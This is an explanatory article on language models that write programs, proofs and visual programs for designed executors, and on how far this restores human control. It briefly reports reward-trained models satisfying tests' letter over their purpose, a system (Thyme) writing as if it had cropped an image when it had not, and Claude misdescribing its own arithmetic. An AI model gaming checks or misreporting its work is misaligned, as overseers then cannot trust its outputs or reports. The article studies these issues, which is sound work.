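# Language models that write programs for designed systems to run, and whether this restores control

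## Learned models, designed systems and the programs that pass between them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on very large collections of software as well as prose, so the same model can draft a letter or write a Python function, a database query, a formula in formal logic or a routine for a robot arm. A person may simply read the output, but increasingly another program runs it, and the result becomes the answer or the action.

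The language model is a *learned component*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data. The interpreter, database or robot controller that runs what the model writes is a *designed component*, meaning that people specified and engineered its behaviour. The program, query, formula, plan or tool call (a structured request naming a function and its arguments) that the model writes is the *artifact*, and the designed component that runs it is its *executor*. Engineers understand executors fairly well and language models rather badly, which raises the question of how much control over the whole system people gain when the model passes the executor an artifact that they can read and check.

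### Written rules and trained weights

An ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app, where customers can tip the driver because a person programmed that in. If the tip comes out wrong, an engineer can look for the line that calculates it and change only that line.

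Nobody writes lines of that kind for a neural network. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Training uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm, but the resulting procedure is in the weights. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener sets the conditions but cannot dictate the shape.

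The basic training task for a language model is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, and training raises this product for the training texts. The model writes code as it writes any other text. It produces a token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again, without running the program.

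Developers then train the model further, with some of this training specific to code. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check scores each output, for instance by running a program against a set of tests, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This favours programs that pass the check, which may not do what the user wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes more generally that the mathematical objective often captures only part of what developers intend.

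The same source lists what developers lose by working this way. They cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge in a new model. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output, because the model spreads its representations across many neurons. No one can offer the quantified assurances that mature safety-critical industries often have to give. Safeguards have failed because a user wrote in a language that was rare in the training data or put a harmful request in the past tense. A hand-written filter also has gaps, but its author can look up what it tests for.

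Learned models are also harder to correct. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), discusses a case in which Google researchers generated pictures of what an image classifier responded to under the label "dumbbell". The pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers could see the fault, and could have found out which neurons responded to arms, but it is hard to say which group of neurons to alter. Researchers in that position typically retrain the network, perhaps on pictures of dumbbells that nobody is holding, instead of editing its weights directly.

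Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained models, has narrowed this gap but not closed it. In spring 2025, Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million "features", combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model. He guessed that even a small model contains a billion or more, and bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years. This problem of scale is why methods of control that don't require understanding a model's weights look attractive.

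### Twelve trays of rolls

Suppose a bakery bakes 12 trays of 24 rolls, and 37 rolls come back unsold. Someone asks a language model for an arithmetic expression, instead of a number, that gives how many rolls the bakery sold. The model writes `12*24-37`. A Python interpreter splits the expression into numbers and operators, multiplies first to get 288, then subtracts 37 and returns 251.

Suppose the model misreads the question, treats the returned rolls as extra stock and writes `12*24+37`. The interpreter returns 325 just as reliably, with no error message, because the expression is well formed and the interpreter has no information about the rolls. It would have stopped with a syntax error if the model had left off the last number, but it cannot detect that the plus sign should be a minus.

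Someone who compares the expression with the question will quickly spot the plus sign. A programmer could also have added an automatic check, though how much it catches depends on what the programmer thought to check. A rule that a bakery never sells more rolls than it bakes would reject 325, but it would accept 215, the plausible result if the model had swapped two digits and written `12*24-73`.

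Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude added 36 and 59 without an interpreter. One path in the model computed the answer's rough size while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. Finding this out took special tools, and Anthropic estimated that such analysis takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words. When a model instead writes `12*24-37` for an interpreter to run, anybody can see what the interpreter computed, though the expression doesn't show how the model chose the minus sign.

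Developers began connecting language models to other software because models working alone were limited to the knowledge in their training data and were poor at exact computation. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes three early systems. MRKL used the language model as a router that sent subproblems to specialised modules, OpenAI's Codex generated executable code, and SayCan let a model guide a robot's choice of actions. Program-aided reasoning, in which a model writes its intermediate steps as code, was one of many prompting methods that followed in 2022 and 2023. Developers then began training models to use tools, at first from examples and more recently by reinforcement learning.

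### Programs that call a model

At the bakery the model writes the program, but a person can instead write an ordinary program that calls a language model at fixed points, much as it might call a spell-checker. Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2023) named this design in *Large Language Model Programs*. The program keeps track of progress and, on each call, gives the model only the instructions and material for that step.

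Schlag and colleagues' example was a set of 918 yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether the members of the band The Police could make lawful arrests. Each question came with many Wikipedia paragraphs, most of them irrelevant, which together were too long for the model to take in at once. The model, OPT-175B, had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers wrote a program in two parts, one to pick out useful paragraphs and one to build a chain of reasoning from them.

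The first version of the filter failed. It asked the model whether a given paragraph was relevant, and the model was right 53% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers instead had the program rank the paragraphs by the probability the model assigned to the question after each one. With one relevant paragraph among 100, this ranking put the relevant one first 79% of the time and in the top five 93% of the time.

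The second part generates the reasoning one step at a time, with a different paragraph in the prompt for each candidate step. The program measures how much the paragraph and the question each raise a candidate's probability, then adds the candidate with the best combined score to the chain, so steps unrelated to the evidence or the question score badly. Accuracy was 66.4%, against 60.1% when the model reasoned step by step in a single prompt. When the researchers gave the model the necessary facts, accuracy reached about 81%, so the program achieved less than a third of the improvement that came from supplying those facts.

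OPT-175B is weak by 2026 standards and the percentages are dated, but the way the work was done is less so. Because the filter was a separate step with its own test, Schlag and colleagues could see that it was failing and replace it. The loop over paragraphs is also plain Python, so it applies the same steps to every paragraph, however many there are. The researchers acknowledge that someone must already understand the right procedure, and that the model loses flexibility by having to follow it.

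Current agents, systems that act over many steps with little supervision, mix the two designs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and stores the state. People write the harness, and the harness calls the model, as in the question-answering program. But the model may return a program or a tool call, which the harness passes to an executor, so the model's output determines much of what happens inside the loop that the designers fixed.

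### Control and opacity

Controlling a system of this kind means being able to *predict* what it will do, *restrict* it in advance so that some actions are impossible whatever the input, *stop or correct* it when it goes wrong, and *trace* a failure to its cause. ISO's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers some of this in engineering terms. It deals with the observability of a system's state, which bears on prediction and tracing, and with the process of transferring control and the resources required, which bear on stopping.

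People can have these abilities with one component and lack them with the next. Anyone who knows arithmetic can predict what `12*24-37` will return, but not which expression the model will write if the customer words the question differently. An engineer can restrict the interpreter to digits and four operators so that no expression can delete a file. Correcting the wrong answer takes one keystroke, but the model may make the same mistake again. It is quick to trace 325 back to the plus sign, but tracing it further requires examining the model's weights.

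Opacity needs the same care, because a system can be clear in one respect and obscure in another. Creel treats opacity as a lack of transparency and distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Being able to read each line is not enough for this; one has to understand how the parts together bring about the result.
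- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on that machine and with those data.

Having one form of transparency does not guarantee another, and many of Creel's examples come from hand-written software. Climate models accumulate "kludges", local patches that make the code work for no principled reason, until it is no longer clear which algorithm the whole model carries out. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation through two standard cosmology packages and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. When a cosmic ray flips a bit in a balloon-borne telescope, studying the algorithm or the code will not reveal it without knowledge of what happened in that run. A component's behaviour can therefore come from design without anyone understanding all of it.

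With neural networks, the main difficulty is functional transparency. A machine-learning system involves two algorithms, the learning algorithm and the one the network learns. Researchers know the learning algorithm in full. They also have the weights, so for a smaller network they could trace every neuron's response to a picture and work out which label the network will give. They would still not know why the network gave that label, or how much each neuron contributed.

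The bakery's expression has all three forms of transparency for anyone who can do the sum. A program of many thousands of lines may lack structural transparency as badly as a climate model does, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Creel deliberately leaves out opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training, so the scheme doesn't cover a baker who cannot read Python. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) have since worked towards a more comprehensive taxonomy in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, because they think the best way to achieve transparency varies from case to case.

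Two opposed arguments start from these facts. According to the *restoration argument*, people regain control over a trained system when it acts only through artifacts that they or their machines can check. According to the *relocation argument*, the model's choice of which artifact to write is still opaque.

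## Correctness by construction in the automatic programming research of the 1970s

The restoration argument assumes that people or machines check an artifact after a model has written it. Around 1970, researchers in a field they called automatic programming had a more ambitious plan, in which a machine would derive a program from a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do but not how, by steps that each preserve correctness. Computer scientists call this *correctness by construction*. The program would come with a proof that it met the specification, so nobody would have to test it for that.

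### Reading a program off a proof

Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, turned the writing of a program into the proving of a theorem. Let R(x, y) mean that y is an acceptable output for the input x. The theorem is then

∀x ∃y R(x, y)

or, in words, for every input x there is an acceptable output y. Green gave such statements to QA3, a theorem prover, which is a program that searches for a chain of logical steps from a set of axioms to a given conclusion.

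Mathematicians can sometimes prove that something exists without finding it, but Green needed a *constructive* proof, which produces the thing itself. QA3 used proof by contradiction, assuming that no acceptable y exists, but it carried an extra term through the proof to keep track of y. Whenever a step replaced y with something more definite, QA3 made the same replacement in the extra term, so that term held the answer when QA3 reached the contradiction.

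One of Green's puzzles shows why a proof of existence is not enough. Action i takes a machine from point a to either b or c, unpredictably. Action j leads from b to the goal, and action k leads there from c. QA3 proved that the goal was reachable and answered "i then j, or i then k". This answer is true, but no machine can carry it out. Green then added axioms for a location test and a conditional instruction, which allow the answer "do i, then do j if you are at b, and otherwise k".

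QA3 also wrote a program that puts two numbers in order, returning the pair unchanged if the first is smaller and swapping them if not. Sorting a list of any length was much harder. In Green's first formulation, the user supplied the name of the function, a helper function for merging, and the assumption that the program already worked on a list one item shorter. Even then, QA3 could not find the program in a reasonable time until the axioms were changed. Green nevertheless claimed that programs written by this method "have no errors".

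### The larger of two numbers

A program that returns the larger of two numbers x and y is small enough to derive by hand, and it shows what Green's claim covers. The specification asks for a z that meets three conditions:

- z ≥ x
- z ≥ y
- z = x or z = y

To prove that such a z always exists, take any x and y. Either x ≥ y or x < y. If x ≥ y, choose z = x. The first and third conditions hold because z is x, and the second is the case we are in. If x < y, choose z = y, and the three conditions hold for matching reasons. There are no other cases, and the choices made along the way give the program:

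`if x ≥ y then x else y`

The proof's split into two cases has become the program's conditional. Richard Waldinger found this correspondence in his 1969 doctoral thesis on extracting programs from proofs. He also found that mathematical induction in the proof becomes recursion, in which a program calls itself on a smaller input.

Without the third condition, the program `|x| + |y|` would meet the specification, because the sum of two absolute values is never less than either number. Given 3 and 5, it returns 8. The proof is sound and the program is correct by the specification, but whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output be one of the two numbers. A similar omission is possible in sorting. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, require the output list to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input. Without the second requirement,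 a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

The axioms can be wrong too. Green derived plans for a robot from axioms about what happens when it pushes an object, and warned that such descriptions of the real world are at best approximations. A pushed box may not end up exactly where the axiom implies it will. Green therefore wanted the robot to check after each action whether the predicted condition held, and to replan if it did not.

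### Where recursion comes from

Early theorem provers handled induction badly, so they had difficulty producing programs with loops or recursion. Manna and Waldinger's method, published in a journal in 1980, made induction one of the rules of derivation. The method uses a table with three columns. The first holds assertions, which the prover may assume, and the second holds goals, only one of which it has to prove. The third holds the piece of program that would meet the specification if the goal beside it were true. When the prover combines two goals that cover different cases, it joins their pieces of program with "if … then … else".

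Manna and Waldinger work through integer division. Given i ≥ 0 and j > 0, the program `div(i, j)` must find a y such that i = y·j + z for some remainder z, with 0 ≤ z < j. The derivation goes roughly as follows:

1. Try y = 0. The equation becomes i = z, which is allowed when i < j. In that case the output 0 is correct.
2. Try y = y₁ + 1. The equation becomes i = y₁·j + j + z, or i − j = y₁·j + z. This is the original problem with i − j in place of i.
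3. Induction lets the prover assume that `div` already works on smaller inputs. Since j is positive, i − j is smaller than i, and it is not negative as long as j ≤ i. In that case `div(i − j, j)` supplies y₁, and the output `div(i − j, j) + 1` is correct.
4. Either i < j or j ≤ i, so the two outputs together cover every input:

`div(i, j) = if i < j then 0 else div(i − j, j) + 1`

For 7 and 3, the program calls itself with 4 and 3, then with 1 and 3. The last call returns 0, and adding 1 twice gives 2. The proof also shows that the program always stops, because the first number shrinks at every call and never falls below zero. If the third column tracks z instead of y, the same proof yields a program for the remainder.

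Manna and Waldinger did all this on paper, and said in 1978 that no implementation of the method existed. They did have a running system, DEDALUS, which *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979) describes as rewriting a specification by fixed rules until it becomes a program.

### Formal symbols or ordinary language

In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra wanted human programmers to work in a similar way. He argued that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. Proving a finished program correct only adds to the programmer's work, so program and proof should "grow hand in hand". The programmer should decide what a convincing proof would look like, then write a program to fit it. For example, nobody should write a loop without proving that it ends and stating what remains true on each pass. Dijkstra saw no way to enforce such rules mechanically, because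 that seemed to require an automatic theorem prover, so he left them to the programmer's discipline.

He thought that this kind of discipline could make large systems virtually free of bugs by the end of the 1970s. Three years later, Balzer (1975), in *Imprecise Program Specification*, still found software unreliable, late and expensive. Balzer expected the disciplined approach to prolong the crisis as systems grew more complex. He wanted to automate programming so that people who knew their own field, but not computers, could describe what they needed in ordinary language.

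Dijkstra thought this was a mistake. *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (Dijkstra, 1978) argues that the choice of interface changes the total amount of work for person and machine, because communicating across the interface is itself work, and a bad choice can add to the labour on both sides. Formal notation has the advantage that a text need only obey a few simple rules to be legitimate, and those rules exclude a lot of nonsense that is hard to avoid in English or Dutch. He pointed to the history of mathematics, which in his account stagnated while people wrote it in words and pictures, and advanced rapidly with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz. He guessed that if computers had accepted only ordinary language from the start, computer scientists would have spent most of their effort finding a way from there to a usable formal system.

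He also suspected that machines programmable in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use. Language models have since shown that people can build them. His point about formal notation has held up better, and today's designs still depend on such notation. The question about the bakery, for example, is written in English but reaches the interpreter as `12*24-37`.

### Sixty-one gaps in a manual

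A year before Dijkstra's note, Balzer, Goldman and Wile (1977) argued in *Informality in Program Specifications* that computers should accept informal specifications. Every formal specification starts as an informal idea. People can either type that idea into a computer, which can then help to make it precise, or keep it in their heads and do the whole translation by hand. Balzer and his colleagues had studied real specifications in English and found that the writers constantly left out details that they relied on readers to infer from context.

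Their prototype tried to fill in what a description left out. One test used a manual's description of a system that searched incoming messages for keywords and sent them to the right offices. The description had about 61 gaps, including 22 places where it referred to something without fully identifying it, 18 where it named an action without specifying what the action applied to, and 7 where it left the order of steps unstated. The prototype listed possible ways to fill each gap, then traced the resulting program with placeholders in place of real messages. It discarded combinations that made no sense as programs, such as one that used an item before anything had produced it. If several readings remained, it could ask the user.

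The prototype filled all the gaps correctly but one. According to the manual, punctuation had to be stripped from each message before the keyword search, but the prototype's program then sent the offices the stripped text instead of the original. Like `12*24+37`, this was a well-formed program for the wrong task. Balzer and colleagues expected such mistakes, which human intermediaries make too, and therefore wanted the system to record its assumptions so that users could correct them. The score is less impressive than it looks because people had bracketed the English by hand so that the prototype didn't have to parse it, and the researchers had been adding capabilities as each new example exposed a problem. The prototype could also expose faults in a manual. In a second test, on scheduling a satellite channel, one of its checks failed because the manual left out how to calculate the length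 of a transmission.

In the 1975 paper, Balzer had already concluded that programs would still need testing even if the code-writing step never made an error, because the machine might misread the request. An earlier version of the message example contained such a misreading. According to the manual, the number of copies an office received was "a function of" whether the office had to act on the message or was only being informed. The system treated this as the only factor, but the manual's author had others in mind. Balzer thought that only someone watching the finished program run would notice the mistake.

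### The cash machine

Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, organised their criticism of the field around six myths. The myths rested on an idea familiar from cocktail parties, of a system that takes a brief requirement from somebody who knows nothing about programming, works equally well in every field and needs no further help. One myth was that the requirement can be complete.

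Their example is the software for a cash machine. To withdraw money, the customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and an amount, and takes the cash. A complete requirement would also have to specify the layout of every screen and printed slip, or at least how to judge them. It would have to specify what the machine compares the password with, how the bank protects that record from its own staff, how quickly the machine must respond, and what happens if someone has tampered with the card. It would have to list every error that could occur in the customer's input, the machine, the bank's central computer and the lines between them, with a response to each. The bank also wants the program to be efficient, easy to modify and cheap, and these aims conflict.

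Rich and Waters disagree with people who compare requirements to contracts as if the text could contain everything that matters. They argue that contracts work only when both sides act in good faith, because a party that wants to cheat can usually do so without breaking the letter of the agreement. A programmer, human or automatic, therefore has to make sensible assumptions about whatever the requirement leaves out. This takes knowledge of the field, since nobody can be brief with a listener who doesn't know what the words imply. A theorem prover makes no such assumptions, so it will accept both `|x| + |y|` and the program the user wanted if both meet the specification.

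Proving that a program meets an incomplete specification can still be worthwhile. A bank could specify that no withdrawal exceeds the customer's balance, prove that its software obeys this rule, and leave the look of its screens to a designer. The proof would cover only that rule, and the bank would have to rely on testing and good judgement for everything else.

### Why the programme stayed small

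The search for proofs was the most immediate obstacle. At each step a prover can apply many rules to many facts, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the proof. According to Rich and Waters, no automatic method in 1992 could prove the theorems needed for programs of realistic size. Deductive systems usually needed guidance from their users, and people who want to avoid programming probably want to avoid theorem proving too. In *Knowledge and Reasoning In Program Synthesis* (1975), Manna and Waldinger simulated their derivations by hand and admitted that some of the techniques they needed seemed equivalent to well-known unsolved problems in artificial intelligence.

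Even a perfect prover would have needed specifications, which were hard to write and to read. Rich and Waters use two English sentences to describe a program that recognises an octal (base-eight) number and returns its value, or −1 if the input is not such a number. The same description in logic takes several dense lines of nested conditions, and they concede that it is far from obvious that those lines define the value of an octal number. A user who cannot tell whether the specification is right gains little from a proof that the program satisfies it.

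The method did find uses in narrow fields, where experts could write the axioms once and reuse them. NASA's Amphion system, which built programs for planetary astronomers by theorem proving, helped to plan photography for the Cassini-Huygens mission to Saturn. Research continues, and *Program Synthesis in Saturation* (Hozzová, Kovács and colleagues, 2024) extends Vampire, a modern theorem prover, so that it assembles a program while it proves the specification. When Vampire finds an output that works under some condition, it stores the pair as one branch of the program and continues the proof assuming the condition is false, until the branches cover every case. The user lists the operations a computer can evaluate, and the program uses only those. The extension is limited to programs without recursion, so it can produce programs of the form `if x ≥ y then x else y`, but not the division program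 above, which calls itself.

### What a language model leaves out and what it adds

Green's claim rested on a specification, a derivation and a proof. A language model asked for the same program works without any of these by default. It starts from a prose request instead of a specification, then writes the program token by token, with no rule to ensure that each step preserves correctness. Models can now write proofs that other software checks, but they don't usually provide one unless somebody asks.

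In exchange, language models remove two obstacles that the earlier systems could not overcome. They accept informal requests without anyone bracketing the sentences by hand, and they have broad knowledge of the fields that people ask about. Rich and Waters ruled out a system that was at once easy for anyone to use, general in scope and fully automatic, because it would need expert knowledge of every field. They saw no hint that artificial intelligence was close to that. A single current model can discuss accounting, bank cards and octal numbers and draft code for all three.

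This knowledge helps a model make the sensible assumptions that Rich and Waters asked for, but reinforcement learning may teach it to satisfy the letter of the tests at the expense of their purpose. The prototype of Balzer and his colleagues recorded each assumption it made. A language model can list its assumptions if someone asks, but it can also write the code without mentioning them, which makes them easier to lose track of. If a bank asks for a withdrawal routine and doesn't say what to do if the line to the central computer fails halfway through, the model may settle the question in a line or two of code that nobody at the bank knows to look for.

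## Readable programs built from opaque parts: neural module networks and visual programming

A routine for withdrawing cash would normally call other functions, such as one that looks up the customer's balance. Someone can follow the routine without reading the balance function, as long as that function does what its name suggests. Engineers call this way of building software *modularity*, and it is a large part of why people can understand big programs.

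If the look-up is ordinary code, a reader who doubts it can open it and check. But some *primitives*, the ready-made functions that an artifact may call, are trained networks. Nobody knows how to write a reliable `find("mug")` by hand, so developers train a network to mark the mugs in a photograph, and a reader who opens that function sees only weights. The program that calls `find` may be four lines long and clear, but its reader can judge `find` itself only by its name and its track record.

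### A new network for every question

Take the question "How many mugs are to the left of the laptop?" A single network trained on pictures, questions and answers would return a number and nothing else. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, instead assembled a different network for each question out of small reusable ones, the modules. With the names simplified a little, the method works like this:

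1. An off-the-shelf grammar parser analyses the question, and fixed rules turn the result into a layout: `count(left_of(find[mug], find[laptop]))`.
2. The system connects one module for each name in the layout. `find[mug]` turns the picture into a heat map, a grid of numbers that should be high wherever there is a mug, and `find[laptop]` does the same for laptops.
3. `left_of` shifts the laptop's heat to the left and keeps only the mug heat that overlaps with it.
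4. `count` turns the remaining heat into a probability for each possible answer.
5. Training on the right answers adjusts the weights of all the connected modules together.

The `find[mug]` module is trained without annotations showing where the mugs are. Andreas and colleagues stress that the module names are only "a notational convenience", and that `find[cat]` does not start out as a cat recogniser. They relied on reusing each module across questions to give it its meaning. The same `find[mug]` is used in questions about the colour of a mug and about whether there is a mug on the shelf, so weights that respond to mugs should help with all of them.

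This worked well on artificial pictures of coloured shapes. The assembled networks answered 90.6% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 65.3% for a conventional network and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. When the researchers removed the longest questions from the training data, the assembled networks still answered 89.7% of them correctly. The colour detectors the researchers inspected also behaved as their names suggested.

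Questions about photographs were harder. For these, the full system averaged the modules' answer with that of a second network that read only the question, because some answers can reasonably be guessed without looking, such as the color of a bear. On one test set, the combination scored 54.8%. The modules alone scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of an earlier network that never saw the picture. The readable layout therefore described only part of what produced the answer.

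### Whether the modules do what their names say

For five years, researchers mostly judged modules by looking at a few examples. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured them systematically in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. They called a network *module-wise faithful* if each module's output was what a person reading the program would expect. Without this property, the program is not a faithful explanation of the answer, because it does not match the process that produced it.

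Their visual task was to decide whether a sentence such as "All the dogs are black" was true of a pair of photographs. The researchers supplied correct programs, so no error could come from the parser. A separate detector proposed boxes around objects, and each module gave every box a probability of belonging in its output. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should select. The researchers used F1 to score the overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a module selects wrong boxes or misses right ones. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the detector did not always propose a suitable box.

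Trained on answers alone, the most accurate modular version got 71.2% of the sentences right, almost as many as a comparable network without modules (71.7%). The modular version's module score was 0.11. In the example about the dogs, it correctly answered "false", but `find[dogs]` had missed one of them. The module was doing part of the next step, `filter[black]`, as well as its own. In another example, the output of `find` was meaningless for most boxes, but `count` still returned the correct number, three.

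The second example points to a cause. The `count` module in this version had access to the visual features of the boxes as well as the probabilities from earlier modules, so it could learn to find the objects itself. Training rewarded the correct total regardless of which module found the objects.

Subramanian and colleagues tried three remedies. They replaced `count` with simpler versions that had no access to the picture. They kept the surrounding words out of each module's input, because a language model's internal representation of "car" in "red car" may already include the redness. They trained `find` and `filter` beforehand on pictures with labelled boxes.

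| Version | Accuracy | Module score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| `count` sees the picture | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| `count` also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with surrounding words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with labelled boxes instead of hidden words | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The best combination lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and more than quadrupled the module score, though only to about half the maximum. Quality also varied with how common an object was. `find[dogs]` averaged 0.71, but the same module scored 0.05 on safety pins, and a reader could not see this difference from the program.

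Questions about written passages showed a similar trade-off. One module, `extract-answer`, could skip the reasoning steps and take an answer straight from the text. Removing it made the other modules more faithful but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. Training the intermediate steps directly improved faithfulness without lowering performance. It also raised the score of a network trained on questions about maximums from 32.3 to 78.3 when tested on questions about minimums. The visual networks showed no such benefit, and the least faithful of them tended to generalise best. Developers who care only about right answers therefore won't reliably end up with faithful modules.

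### Language models as the authors of visual programs

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) dropped the joint training. Its system, VisProg, gave the language model GPT-3 a few example instructions with hand-written programs, then a new instruction. GPT-3 wrote a program for the new instruction without seeing the picture, and an interpreter ran it line by line. The program could call 20 modules, some of them conventional code for jobs such as cropping or counting, and others vision models that different teams had already trained.

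A pretrained detector cannot learn to do the work of `count`, because it is not trained further on final answers. This removes the cause of the drift that Subramanian and colleagues found, although the detector can still be wrong.

VisProg scored 50.5% on a set of questions that needed several steps, against 47.8% for the question-answering model that it used as one of its modules. On sentences about pairs of photographs it scored 62.4%, well below the 76.3% of a model trained for the task. VisProg also displayed the input and output of every step, and users corrected the system with the help of this display, without knowing anything about the detector's weights. They reworded their instructions, for example by asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item", and the score for tagging objects with the right names rose from 63.7 to 75.7.

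A few months later, *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) introduced a system of the same name that used ordinary Python. Its language model, Codex, received a list of functions with their inputs, outputs and descriptions, but not their code. Asked how many muffins each child in a picture could fairly have, Codex wrote a program that found the muffins and the children, then divided the number of muffins by the number of children. ViperGPT set records at the time among systems not trained for the particular task. It scored 72.0% at locating the object that a phrase describes, compared with 58.6% for the best earlier system, and 48.1% on the multi-step questions, compared with 44.7% for the vision-language model BLIP-2.

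Surís and colleagues wrote that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true of the calculation, because Python computes the answer from the intermediate values. But those values may be wrong, and the researchers considered it impractical to check each module's output because nobody has labelled the correct ones. They instead replaced one function at a time with a dummy and measured how far accuracy fell. This test can show which functions matter, but not which pictures they fail on.

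### The missed mug

Suppose a photograph shows a laptop with three mugs to its left, one of them white and standing against a white wall. For the question about the mugs, a system like ViperGPT might write:

```
mugs = image.find("mug")
laptop = image.find("laptop")[0]
left = [m for m in mugs if m.horizontal_center < laptop.horizontal_center]
return len(left)
```

The program is right, but the detector behind `find` marks only two mugs, and the answer is 2.

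A reader who displays the intermediate values can trace this error in a minute or so. The list `mugs` contains two boxes, but the photograph shows three mugs. The laptop's box is in the right place, both mugs in the list are to the left of it, and the length of the list is 2, so the fault must be in the first line. The reader can confirm this by drawing the third box by hand and rerunning the rest, which gives 3. If a single network had returned 2, the reader could not have told whether it had overlooked a mug, misjudged a position or miscounted.

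The program does not show why the detector missed the white mug. The cause may be the pale background, the angle of the handle or a shortage of white mugs in the training data. In Creel's terms, the reader has run transparency for the four lines but lacks functional transparency for `find`. An engineer can try the word "cup" or install a better detector, and either may fix this photograph, but the engineer still won't know which other mugs the system will miss. A proof about the program could establish that it counts every returned box whose centre is left of the laptop's, but any conclusion about mugs would require an axiom that `find` returns all of them and nothing else.

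Tracing the fault also required someone to look at the photograph. With ten thousand photographs and no labels, nobody would notice most of the missed mugs. Some errors would cancel out. If the detector had also mistaken a bowl on the left for a mug, the answer would have been 3, which is correct, and checking only the answer would have revealed neither error.

Ge, Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Visual Programming*, examined 50 wrong answers from a system in which the language model splits a question into parts and writes a separate function for each. They attributed 52% to the vision models that the programs called and 40% to the logic of the programs. They also timed 15 people, who understood the purpose of the system's top-level code faster than that of programs written in one piece. The readers did not see the functions that this code called, so the test measured how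 quickly they understood what a program was meant to do, not whether the program did it.

### How much of the work the program does

A visual program can also be readable because it contains very little. ViperGPT's functions included `simple_query`, which passes a question about the picture to BLIP-2, a model that can answer many such questions alone. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, tested how much the other functions contributed. ViperGPT had originally used a different selection of functions for each benchmark. When the researchers gave it the full list every time, its average advantage over BLIP-2 fell from 8.7 points to −0.8, though they lacked some of the original prompts and could not repeat the set-up exactly. With BLIP-2 as the only module, the system kept 95% of its performance on open-ended questions.

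The system without BLIP-2 kept 84%, so the other modules could replace much of what it did. Still, when a program passes nearly the whole question to one network, a reader can learn little from the program about how the system reached its answer. According to *PropTest* (2024), visual programming systems also use such networks as a fallback when the generated code fails to run, and in those cases the program did not produce the answer.

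### Code for looking more closely

By 2025 and 2026, much of this research had moved to models that take in pictures directly and write code to inspect them. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish two designs in their survey *Beyond NL2Code*. In the older one, used by ViperGPT, the program's output is the answer. In the newer one, often called "thinking with images", the program produces another picture, such as an enlarged crop or a sketch with added lines, and the model looks at that picture before it answers. This allows inspections that no fixed list of functions provides for. But the learned model now produces the final answer, and that answer need not depend on the new picture.

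Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, measured how often the crops were relevant. The systems had to find a small object in a large photograph and answer a question about it, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether any of their crops contained the object. At least one crop did in only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. A third system, Thyme, called its visual tools in fewer than 10% of its attempts, and often wrote as if it had cropped the picture when it had not.

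Hou and colleagues blame training that rewards the final answer or the mere use of a tool. Subramanian and colleagues found a similar problem in modules trained on answers alone. Hou and colleagues also chose a similar remedy, adding a reward for crops that contain useful evidence. The resulting model produced relevant crops roughly 1.3 to 2 times as often as the other tool-using systems, with no loss of accuracy. But a learned model assigns this reward, and a crop can show the right object without influencing the answer.

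Zhao and colleagues recommend testing for that influence by removing the evidence or altering the picture and checking whether the answer changes. They consider mathematical plots and geometric constructions easier to verify than crops or highlights, because the mathematics provides an outside standard for checking the intermediate picture.

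## Programs as reasoning steps

In visual programs, many errors come from the trained detectors that the programs call. A program for a word problem about money needs no detector and can use Python's designed features for arithmetic, loops, lists and dates. If it runs but gives a wrong answer, the fault is almost always in what the model wrote. Such problems therefore make it fairly easy to isolate what a language model gains from handing its calculations to an interpreter.

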